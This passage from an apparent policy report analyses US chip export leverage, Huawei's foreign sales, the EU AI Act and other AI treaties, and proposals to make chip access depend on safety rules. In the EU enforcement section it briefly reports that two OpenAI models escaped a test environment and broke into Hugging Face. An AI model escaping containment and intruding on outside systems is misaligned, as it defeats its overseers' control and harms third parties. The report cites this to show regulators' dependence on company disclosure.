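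Huawei looks stronger when judged by market share. One of its rotating chairmen, Eric Xu, said in September that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that reliable data were hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* goes further. These shares can rise even if Chinese companies have too few chips, because Nvidia's most advanced processors cannot legally be sold in China. They reflect the restrictions as much as Huawei's success, and they are weak evidence of what it could supply to other countries.

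### The search for foreign buyers

Stan notes that no exports of Ascend chips were confirmed until August 2026. In 2025, Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, but only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the 910C.

| Possible buyer | What is on offer | State of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centres, built within 12 months | Huawei has bid; the State Department has been assembling a rival offer |
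| Malaysia | Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project | Under evaluation in September; no supplier announced |
| Latin America | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud service | Huawei is considering it |

Although the Chinese offer to Egypt was small, the State Department tried to put together a counter-bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft within days, before Xi visited Cairo. Malaysia's purchase would matter more. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the country was leaning towards Huawei for a system meant to give it more control over national data. The purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026), *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. The same article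 cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said that Malaysia regards the decision as purely commercial. The number of chips is unclear (Wang 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). For Latin America, the evidence is one interview with a Huawei executive, in Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

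The United States has tried to make Huawei's chips legally risky to use anywhere. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that Ascend processors had probably been made in breach of American export controls, because Huawei designed them with American software or had them made on American machines. Anyone who bought or used one might therefore be breaking American law. BIS first announced that using the chips anywhere was a violation, but soon softened the wording. No foreign user is known to have faced a penalty.

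### What a rival supplier does to the bargain

Chinese chips raise A in the acceptance condition, C < p(V − A), where A is the value of a state's best substitute for American chips. The size of the increase depends on how many chips Huawei can deliver as well as how good they are. If a full order of Chinese chips would be worth q and Huawei can fill a share s of it, then A = s × q.

Suppose American chips are worth 10 (V), the threat has an even chance of being real (p = 0.5) and q is 6. Suppose also that one government needs a few thousand chips, while a data-centre hub needs hundreds of thousands.

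| Buyer | Share Huawei can fill (s) | A | Highest cost the buyer will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small national project | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Large hub, with Huawei's output still scarce | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Large hub, after Huawei expands | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two buyers is real. Egypt's whole order would take just over 1 per cent of the chips that DeepSeek wants for one site, so Huawei could fill it if Beijing thought it worthwhile, but Huawei could not come close to supplying the Emirates' campus. American leverage should therefore weaken first over small, publicly funded projects and last over the large hubs. The hubs are where a frontier model could be trained, so this order helps Washington govern frontier AI for a few more years.

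American policy can also weaken American leverage. Tanner reports in *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* that Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro to stop sending servers with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If delays and licences reduce V from 10 to 8, the small project will accept a cost of only 1, half as much as before, even though Huawei's chips have not improved.

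The guidance on Ascend chips has the opposite effect because it makes the substitute less attractive. If the small buyer expects a penalty worth 2 for using them, A falls from 6 to 4, and with V back at 10 the buyer will accept a cost of 3 instead of 2. This works only if the buyer believes it will be penalized. Malaysia was considering the 910C sixteen months after BIS had warned against that chip, and if it goes ahead and Washington does nothing, other buyers will take the warning less seriously.

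## The EU AI Act, AI treaties and the spread of safety rules

American chip rules work by withholding supply. The European Union has few AI chips to withhold, but it has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and its AI Act uses access to that market to spread a safety rule.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Cooley, 2026). A Californian developer that sells access to customers in Paris is covered and must appoint a representative in the EU.

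Article 53 requires developers of nearly all general-purpose models to document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

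In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that turns these duties into procedures. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then examines each model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to make a first report, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

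*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers is listed. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

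The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.2 billion. Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply.

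The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No model developer is known to have been fined so far. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

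An incident in July showed how much the Office depends on what companies tell it. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

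### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) how European rules on chemicals, food and privacy spread without treaties or threats. Companies that must meet a strict European standard often find it cheaper to meet it everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. A de jure effect may follow, in which other governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs.

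Bradford names five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict standards, targets that cannot move outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

The EU is a large market, but AI developers can replace European customers more easily than carmakers can. Chips are scarce, so a developer that left could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year, $8 billion of it in the EU. Losing all $8 billion would cost far more than any likely expense of testing and paperwork. But if the developer could resell three-quarters of its EU capacity at the same price, it would lose only $2 billion in sales.

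Enforcement capacity is the weakest point. The Commission has strong legal powers and, Mätzler reports, has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But the developers have far more staff and know their models much better.

The standards are strict compared with other countries' laws, but less so compared with what the leading developers already did. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for testing dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, before the Act came into force. These frameworks already applied worldwide, so they are poor evidence that the EU changed how companies behave everywhere. For these developers, the Act mainly adds a regulator that can check whether they keep their promises and punish them if they don't.

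A developer that serves European customers cannot escape the Act by moving its offices or data centres, but it can withhold products from those customers. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 still denied European companies the right to use the models directly.

The condition about dividing the product matters most, and whether a developer can divide it depends on which part a rule concerns. A developer usually trains a large model once for all its customers. If tests for the AI Office show that the model can help design a pathogen, and the developer retrains it, users in Brazil get the safer version too. Filters, labels and privacy settings, however, are easy to vary by country. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored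 the service about a month later, with a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown after the American letter of June 2026 seems to suggest that access is hard to vary by country, but the letter's terms depended on users' nationality, which is much harder to establish than their location.

European rules on testing and documentation are therefore the most likely to spread through frontier AI, and rules on how companies present their products are the least likely. The Act also leaves a gap specific to AI, because its preamble says the duties should not apply to a model that a developer uses for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer can hold back its most capable model, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos, and use it in its own research.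 Such a model could still be stolen or escape its operators' control, but a rule about market access has little effect on it.

In a 2022 study of the proposed Act, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected both effects for parts of it, especially for large American companies that sell high-risk systems. The Act classes systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing as high-risk. The EU has since postponed the rules for these systems, so nobody can yet test the prediction.

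### Foreign laws that resemble the Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Among the AI laws of large economies, it is the closest to a copy of the EU AI Act.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for safety duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with further criteria |
| Duties above the threshold | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling incidents, report results to the ministry |
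| Sensitive uses such as hiring and credit | "High-risk" rules, postponed | "High-impact" rules |
| Banned uses | Yes, including some social scoring | None |
| Foreign companies | Must appoint a representative | Must appoint one above a certain size |
| Largest fine | For model developers, 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

Korean lawmakers kept the EU AI Act's sorting of AI by risk, its computing threshold and its requirement for a local representative. They left out its bans and set a maximum fine too small to matter much to a large American developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

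South Korea had its own drafts before the EU finished the Act, and the EU neither threatened it nor offered a reward, so learning and emulation explain the similarities between the two laws better than pressure does. Competition probably explains what the Korean law leaves out, because the law was also meant to promote a Korean AI industry, and legislators did not want to give American and Chinese rivals an advantage. There is little sign of Bradford's de jure route, in which exporters who already comply with European law ask for similar rules at home. Korean start-ups mostly complained that the new duties were unclear or too heavy.

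Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed laws late in 2025 that sort AI systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024. Japan often follows European practice on privacy, but its AI law of May 2025 has no penalties.

California may matter more for frontier AI than any of these countries, because most of the leading American developers are based there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law resembles the EU code's safety chapter, but it draws mainly on a report by experts whom the governor had convened. By then the large developers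 were already writing such frameworks, so both the Californian and the European rules partly put existing company practice into law.

Companies first made voluntary safety promises, and several governments then made some of them compulsory, whereas chip controls spread when a government wrote a rule and pressed others to adopt it. This probably also limits what the safety laws can achieve, since companies had chosen promises they could keep.

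### American pressure on European digital law

The United States has used trade leverage against the EU's digital rules while asking Europe to match US export controls. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). The same week, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, saying that member states and parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

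The threats became more specific in August 2025. The joint statement in which the EU agreed to align its technology security requirements with American ones also committed both sides to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers", without mentioning the AI Act. Four days later President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In November Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in European digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral.

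Trump's threat in August would have used access to chips to weaken regulation abroad. Most of the American complaints, though, were about digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, under which it had fined American companies. American officials also objected to the AI rules, writing to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft code of practice and later accusing the Commission of forcing American firms to sign it, Bertuzzi reports.

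On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a wider package on digital law. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). It changed the Act's timetable but kept most of its substance.

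| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: enforcement by the Commission | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in hiring, credit, policing and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
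| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (Pearce 2026), and the amendment gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). These rules weigh most heavily on American developers, so they should have been the first to be dropped or delayed if American pressure had shaped the amendment. The EU instead postponed rules that fall on a much wider group, including European banks, employers, hospitals and makers of machinery and medical devices.

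Those companies had already been asking for relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president whose 2024 competitiveness report had criticised Europe's digital rules, called for a pause on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. In November 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, the French, German and Italian governments had tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the Act.

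The delay also had a practical reason. 高 reports that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would act as its contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August. Lewis Silkin (2026) says the amendment aims to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with such problems.

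European lobbying and slow preparation therefore explain the amendment better than tariffs do, though the argument is not conclusive. American companies also sell hiring and credit software and lobbied for delay, and Trump's threats made it easier for European critics to argue that strict rules were costly. The European chief executives had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, which they did not get.

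American pressure may affect enforcement of the AI Act more than its text. The Commission decides which companies to investigate and how much to fine them, so it can enforce the Act weakly without announcing a change of policy. The first serious case against an American developer will be a better test of that pressure than the amendment. If the Commission expects a fine of a few hundred million euros to bring tariffs that cost European exporters several billion, it has an obvious reason to accept promises from the company instead. The letter of June 2026 gave it another reason for caution, by showing that Washington could cut European users off from a leading model within hours.

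### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Parties to its Framework Convention must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks, give people who are harmed a way to complain, and report to the other parties on what they have done.

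Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI treaty in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel as signatories, but not China. By late October only the EU had ratified the treaty. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. At least three of the fifteen member states that have signed must therefore ratify, along with one more signatory of any kind. Even if all four did so in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027 because of its three-month waiting period.

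The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also mostly exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, which leaves out much of the work of an AI laboratory.

Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the duties directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would carry out the convention for companies through the AI Act, so ratifying required almost nothing new of it. When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. But a country could ratify without adopting any of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the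 convention has no computing threshold, no required tests for dangerous abilities and no fines.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden, and the Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it. The convention is useful for governments that want a common vocabulary for AI and human rights, but it imposes almost no specific requirements on companies training frontier models.

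### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November 2026 to agree on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed on the first day (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

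The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands reproduces in full, addresses frontier AI much more directly than the Council of Europe's treaty does. It covers loss of control, the removal of safeguards from open-weight models, and risks during training and internal use, which the AI Act's market rule largely misses. Its firmest promise is that developers will build ways to shut down models within their control, even before release. Under the declaration, developers will also disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.

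Other passages give signatories more discretion. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practice, so a company satisfied with its current arrangements need not change them. Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries without any. They only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing incident reports. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

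The declaration has no deadlines or penalties. In a video message to a UN summit later that month, Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the call's principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This would turn a voluntary text into trade leverage. France could not do it alone, because the EU sets the conditions for access to its single market. The AI Act's conditions are already stricter, so the idea would change more in countries such as Canada and Japan, where developers face few binding safety rules. Adopting it would also put those governments in direct dispute with Google and Meta, and probably with Washington.

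### The United Nations

At the end of the UN summit, which Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He asked for shared safety measures, common testing methods, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to carry these out. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier AI systems, and that the companies building them must be accountable.

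None of this is binding. The Secretary-General can propose negotiations but cannot start them, and the UN's existing bodies on AI are also advisory. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July, gives every country a place to discuss AI, and an Independent International Scientific Panel supplies shared evidence. They have widened participation a good deal, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

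At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked whether her country should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could lose its business with little effect. A clause that many small countries demanded together would be harder to refuse, and it would not need the consent of the United States or China.

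The Security Council can bind every state, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540. The United States and China can both veto a binding resolution on AI, and they are home to the companies it would have to restrain. They agreed to Resolution 1540 partly because it targeted terrorists and smugglers, not their own industries. A resolution on keeping dangerous models from criminals might therefore pass more easily than one on how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests its models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide which of these to pursue.

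## Proposals to make access to chips depend on AI safety rules

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that a state be allowed to buy advanced chips only if it regulates the AI developers on its territory. This would back safety rules with the threat of losing access to chips. The United Nations can recommend safety baselines for frontier AI, but it has nothing to withhold from states that ignore them. The United States controls chip exports but has attached almost no safety conditions to them. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

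### Four designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and would offer poorer states a share of AI's benefits in return for obeying the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "Pause Button" that would stop any training run above a set size.

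| Proposal | Who sets the rule | Who inspects | What states withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The new organisation, working with national regulators | The organisation audits governments, and governments inspect companies | Entry for products built with AI from uncertified countries, and possibly chips |
| O'Keefe | An intergovernmental body, whose standards members write into their own law | The body's experts and other members | Chips, cloud computing and high-risk models |
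| Belfield | The agency | The agency's auditors, remotely at first and later on site | Large quantities of the newest AI chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Governments, with an expert panel revising the limit | Auditors of chip supply and computing logs | Computing power above the limit |

Aviation regulators already certify countries instead of companies. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's regulator does not meet international standards, it can bar all of that country's airlines, including the well-run ones. Trager and colleagues want the AI organisation to check whether a government has passed its rules and whether it enforces them, as the Financial Action Task Force now does for money laundering. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a developer's offices, which should reassure states worried about industrial secrets. Small states could ask the organisation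 to inspect companies for them.

The plan also addresses the usual weakness of joint sanctions, which is that each state hopes the others will bear the cost. After some lead time, a country could keep its certificate only if its law banned trade with uncertified countries. A government that stopped enforcing the ban would lose its own access, so states could avoid enforcing it only by acting together.

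O'Keefe puts more emphasis on incentives. Members could receive cheap access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash. A state might take the benefits and then leave, so the offer has to be generous without including anything a departing member could keep. Access to a model is safer in this respect than a gift of chips, because the supplier can cut off access.

Belfield proposes reaching the Secure Chips Agreement in stages, starting with a serial number for each advanced AI chip and a registry of owners. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. In a later stage, members would refuse chips to countries whose AI regulation had failed the agency's checks. The rule would not affect most chip trade, because advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation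 Treaty, but the proposed condition is stricter than the treaty's, which requires inspection only of the exported material. Belfield's condition is closer to the full-scope rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992.

The Pause Button would stop large training runs instead of allowing them under certain conditions. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that some regulatory proposals set a ceiling of 10^25 operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took twice that, so a pause at this level would now stop every frontier developer.

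### What inspectors would have to check

Security rules mostly require officials to know where the chips are, but safety rules also require them to know what the chips are computing, which is much harder to establish.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away, could take about 3 milliseconds. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26, and a smuggler could not shorten that time. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because network congestion also causes delays. Someone who managed to copy the chip's secret key could also defeat the check by leaving the copy in Malaysia and taking the chip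 to China.

Cloud billing records and the heavy electricity use of large training runs already offer ways to monitor computation. Ansari also cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has tested it systematically against operators trying to disguise their work. Meters built into the chip would be harder to evade. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. Engineers have not built a working prototype, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

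States would also have to trust the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and verifies what the chip does. A rival government would suspect a hidden weakness in any American design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. The extra processor might raise the cost of security from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to about 10 per cent.

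Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The chance would be over 99 per cent for 5,000 devices, but under 10 per cent for 100. Sampling should therefore work against a state that wants to train a frontier model in secret, since the state would need thousands of compromised chips. Sampling would do little to stop someone stealing a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough for that.

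### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to these plans is the Chip Security Act. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report possible diversion.

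The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists very different methods under the term "mechanism": periodic on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by timed signals. The department would choose among them, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one method would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things out beforehand. The criticism is fair, and the department could meet it by ordering inspections at short notice.

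Chip companies have contradicted one another, and apparently themselves, about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, that the company could carry out the checks. Foster is the only source for this, and the representatives put nothing in writing.

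The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let the United States sell more chips. Without them, it says, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. Malaysia's experience supports the argument, since location data could have shown Malaysian officials where the chips were if the United States had shared it.

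By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Congress's growing interest in chip legislation to the affair involving Nvidia's chief executive. On 4 December, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include in the defence bill the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Congress had not yet voted on a final text, and the dispute over the MATCH Act could change the package.

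The Chip Security Act is a security rule and sets no conditions on what anyone computes. It would still create part of what the early stages of Belfield's proposal need. It covers only chips abroad, so chips in a Texas data centre would need no security mechanism.

### How strict a condition a buyer would accept

The acceptance condition given at the start, C < p(V − A), shows how much safety regulation a chip importer would accept. Suppose the importer values American chips at V = 10, and each step in the table includes the ones above it.

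| Safety condition | Cost to the buyer (C) |
|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | 0.5 |
| A national regulator that tests frontier models and reports incidents | 1.5 |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | 3 |
| Permission from an international body before each large training run | 4.5 |

The buyer's limit depends on the value of rival chips (A) and the probability (p) that it will lose American supply if it refuses. A treaty that cut off violators almost automatically might make p 0.8. If American officials made each decision, p would probably be below 0.5, because they have often changed their minds.

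| Value of rival chips | Strictest condition accepted if p = 0.8 | Strictest condition accepted if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Permission for training runs (limit 5.6) | Foreign inspectors (limit 3.5) |
| 6 | Foreign inspectors (limit 3.2) | National regulator (limit 2.0) |
| 8 | National regulator (limit 1.6) | Location checks (limit 1.0) |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest the order in which conditions would fail. As Huawei's chips improve, buyers would first refuse to ask permission for training runs and then refuse foreign inspectors, though these conditions do the most to verify safety. Buyers would accept location checks the longest. A more reliable threat and benefit-sharing would each make up for some of the loss. A benefit worth 1 would raise the limit in the bottom right corner from 1 to 2, enough for a national regulator. If China joined and sold its chips on the same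 terms, A would fall to about 0, and the limit would be 5 even with p at 0.5.

Buyers also differ in how much they give up by accepting the rules (C). A state with no frontier developers gives up almost nothing by promising to test frontier models, just as the United Arab Emirates had no enrichment industry to lose in 2009. Such states would probably join quickly, which would make the agreement look more successful than it was. A government that fears AI accidents might even want the rules for their own sake, so its C could be close to zero. The hardest to persuade would be the few states that have large clusters and want to train their own models.

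### Leverage cannot bind its holder

Most frontier developers are American and buy their chips at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. American export rules already deny China the best chips, so a safety condition on American exports would mainly govern that tenth and leave the largest risks unchanged.

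Making access to chips depend on AI safety rules would also be hard to defend to buyers. The United States banned foreign bribery by its own companies before other rich countries did, but it has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. An Emirati minister could reasonably ask why G42 should accept tests that no federal statute requires of OpenAI.

Trager and colleagues and Belfield assume that the leading AI states will regulate their own developers first and then use trade to bring in other states. That order is sensible, but the first step depends on domestic politics, where chip leverage doesn't help. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may build frontier models themselves or regulate national champions lightly, and that asking a state to restrain its own military or intelligence projects is harder than asking it to regulate a company. O'Keefe wants procedures that would check the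 "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but a member that controls the chips can ignore them with little consequence.

Limits built into every chip, by contrast, would apply in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi. But only Congress or another part of the US government is well placed to order Nvidia to build them into chips for American customers.

The import ban in Trager and colleagues' plan is another way to put pressure on the United States. If Europe, Japan and others refused products built with AI from uncertified countries, American developers would lose customers until the United States was certified. A small group of countries could start without the United States and invite it in later. However, this pressure would come from consumer markets, and the American response to European digital rules in 2025 suggests that Washington would threaten tariffs and restrictions on chips.

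### What other states could withhold

The United States also depends on others for its chips. Besides ASML's lithography machines, it needs TSMC's factories, which by O'Keefe's figures make about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other essential inputs, from wafers to intellectual property. Outside the alliance, China has already used its rare earths as leverage to get one American export control suspended.

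Data centre sites are another source of leverage, since they need land, power and a willing host. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the United States to keep building data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards so that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake it in compute. A host country could also require any operator on its territory, including American ones, to report large training runs to its regulator. The operator could move elsewhere, but new sites take years to connect to a power grid.

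The Dutch government could in principle go further and use the powers behind its present lithography controls to make licences for new machines depend on whether the users of the finished chips register those chips. This would need a new legal argument. It would also take effect slowly, because machines already in factories would keep working for as long as ASML serviced them.

Nobody would believe the threat of a joint embargo on the United States. ASML sells its best machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so stopping sales would ruin its business, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Suppose an embargo would cause American losses of 50 units and Washington put the chance of one at 2 per cent. Washington would then accept a cost of up to 1 unit to avoid it, which would cover location checks at home but not a regulator.

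These states have a better chance of influencing a rule while the United States still needs their help to enforce it. Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing Chinese factories, and they could ask for something in return. So far the Dutch have asked to make their own decisions, and safety rules for American developers have not come up in public.

### China, money and evasion

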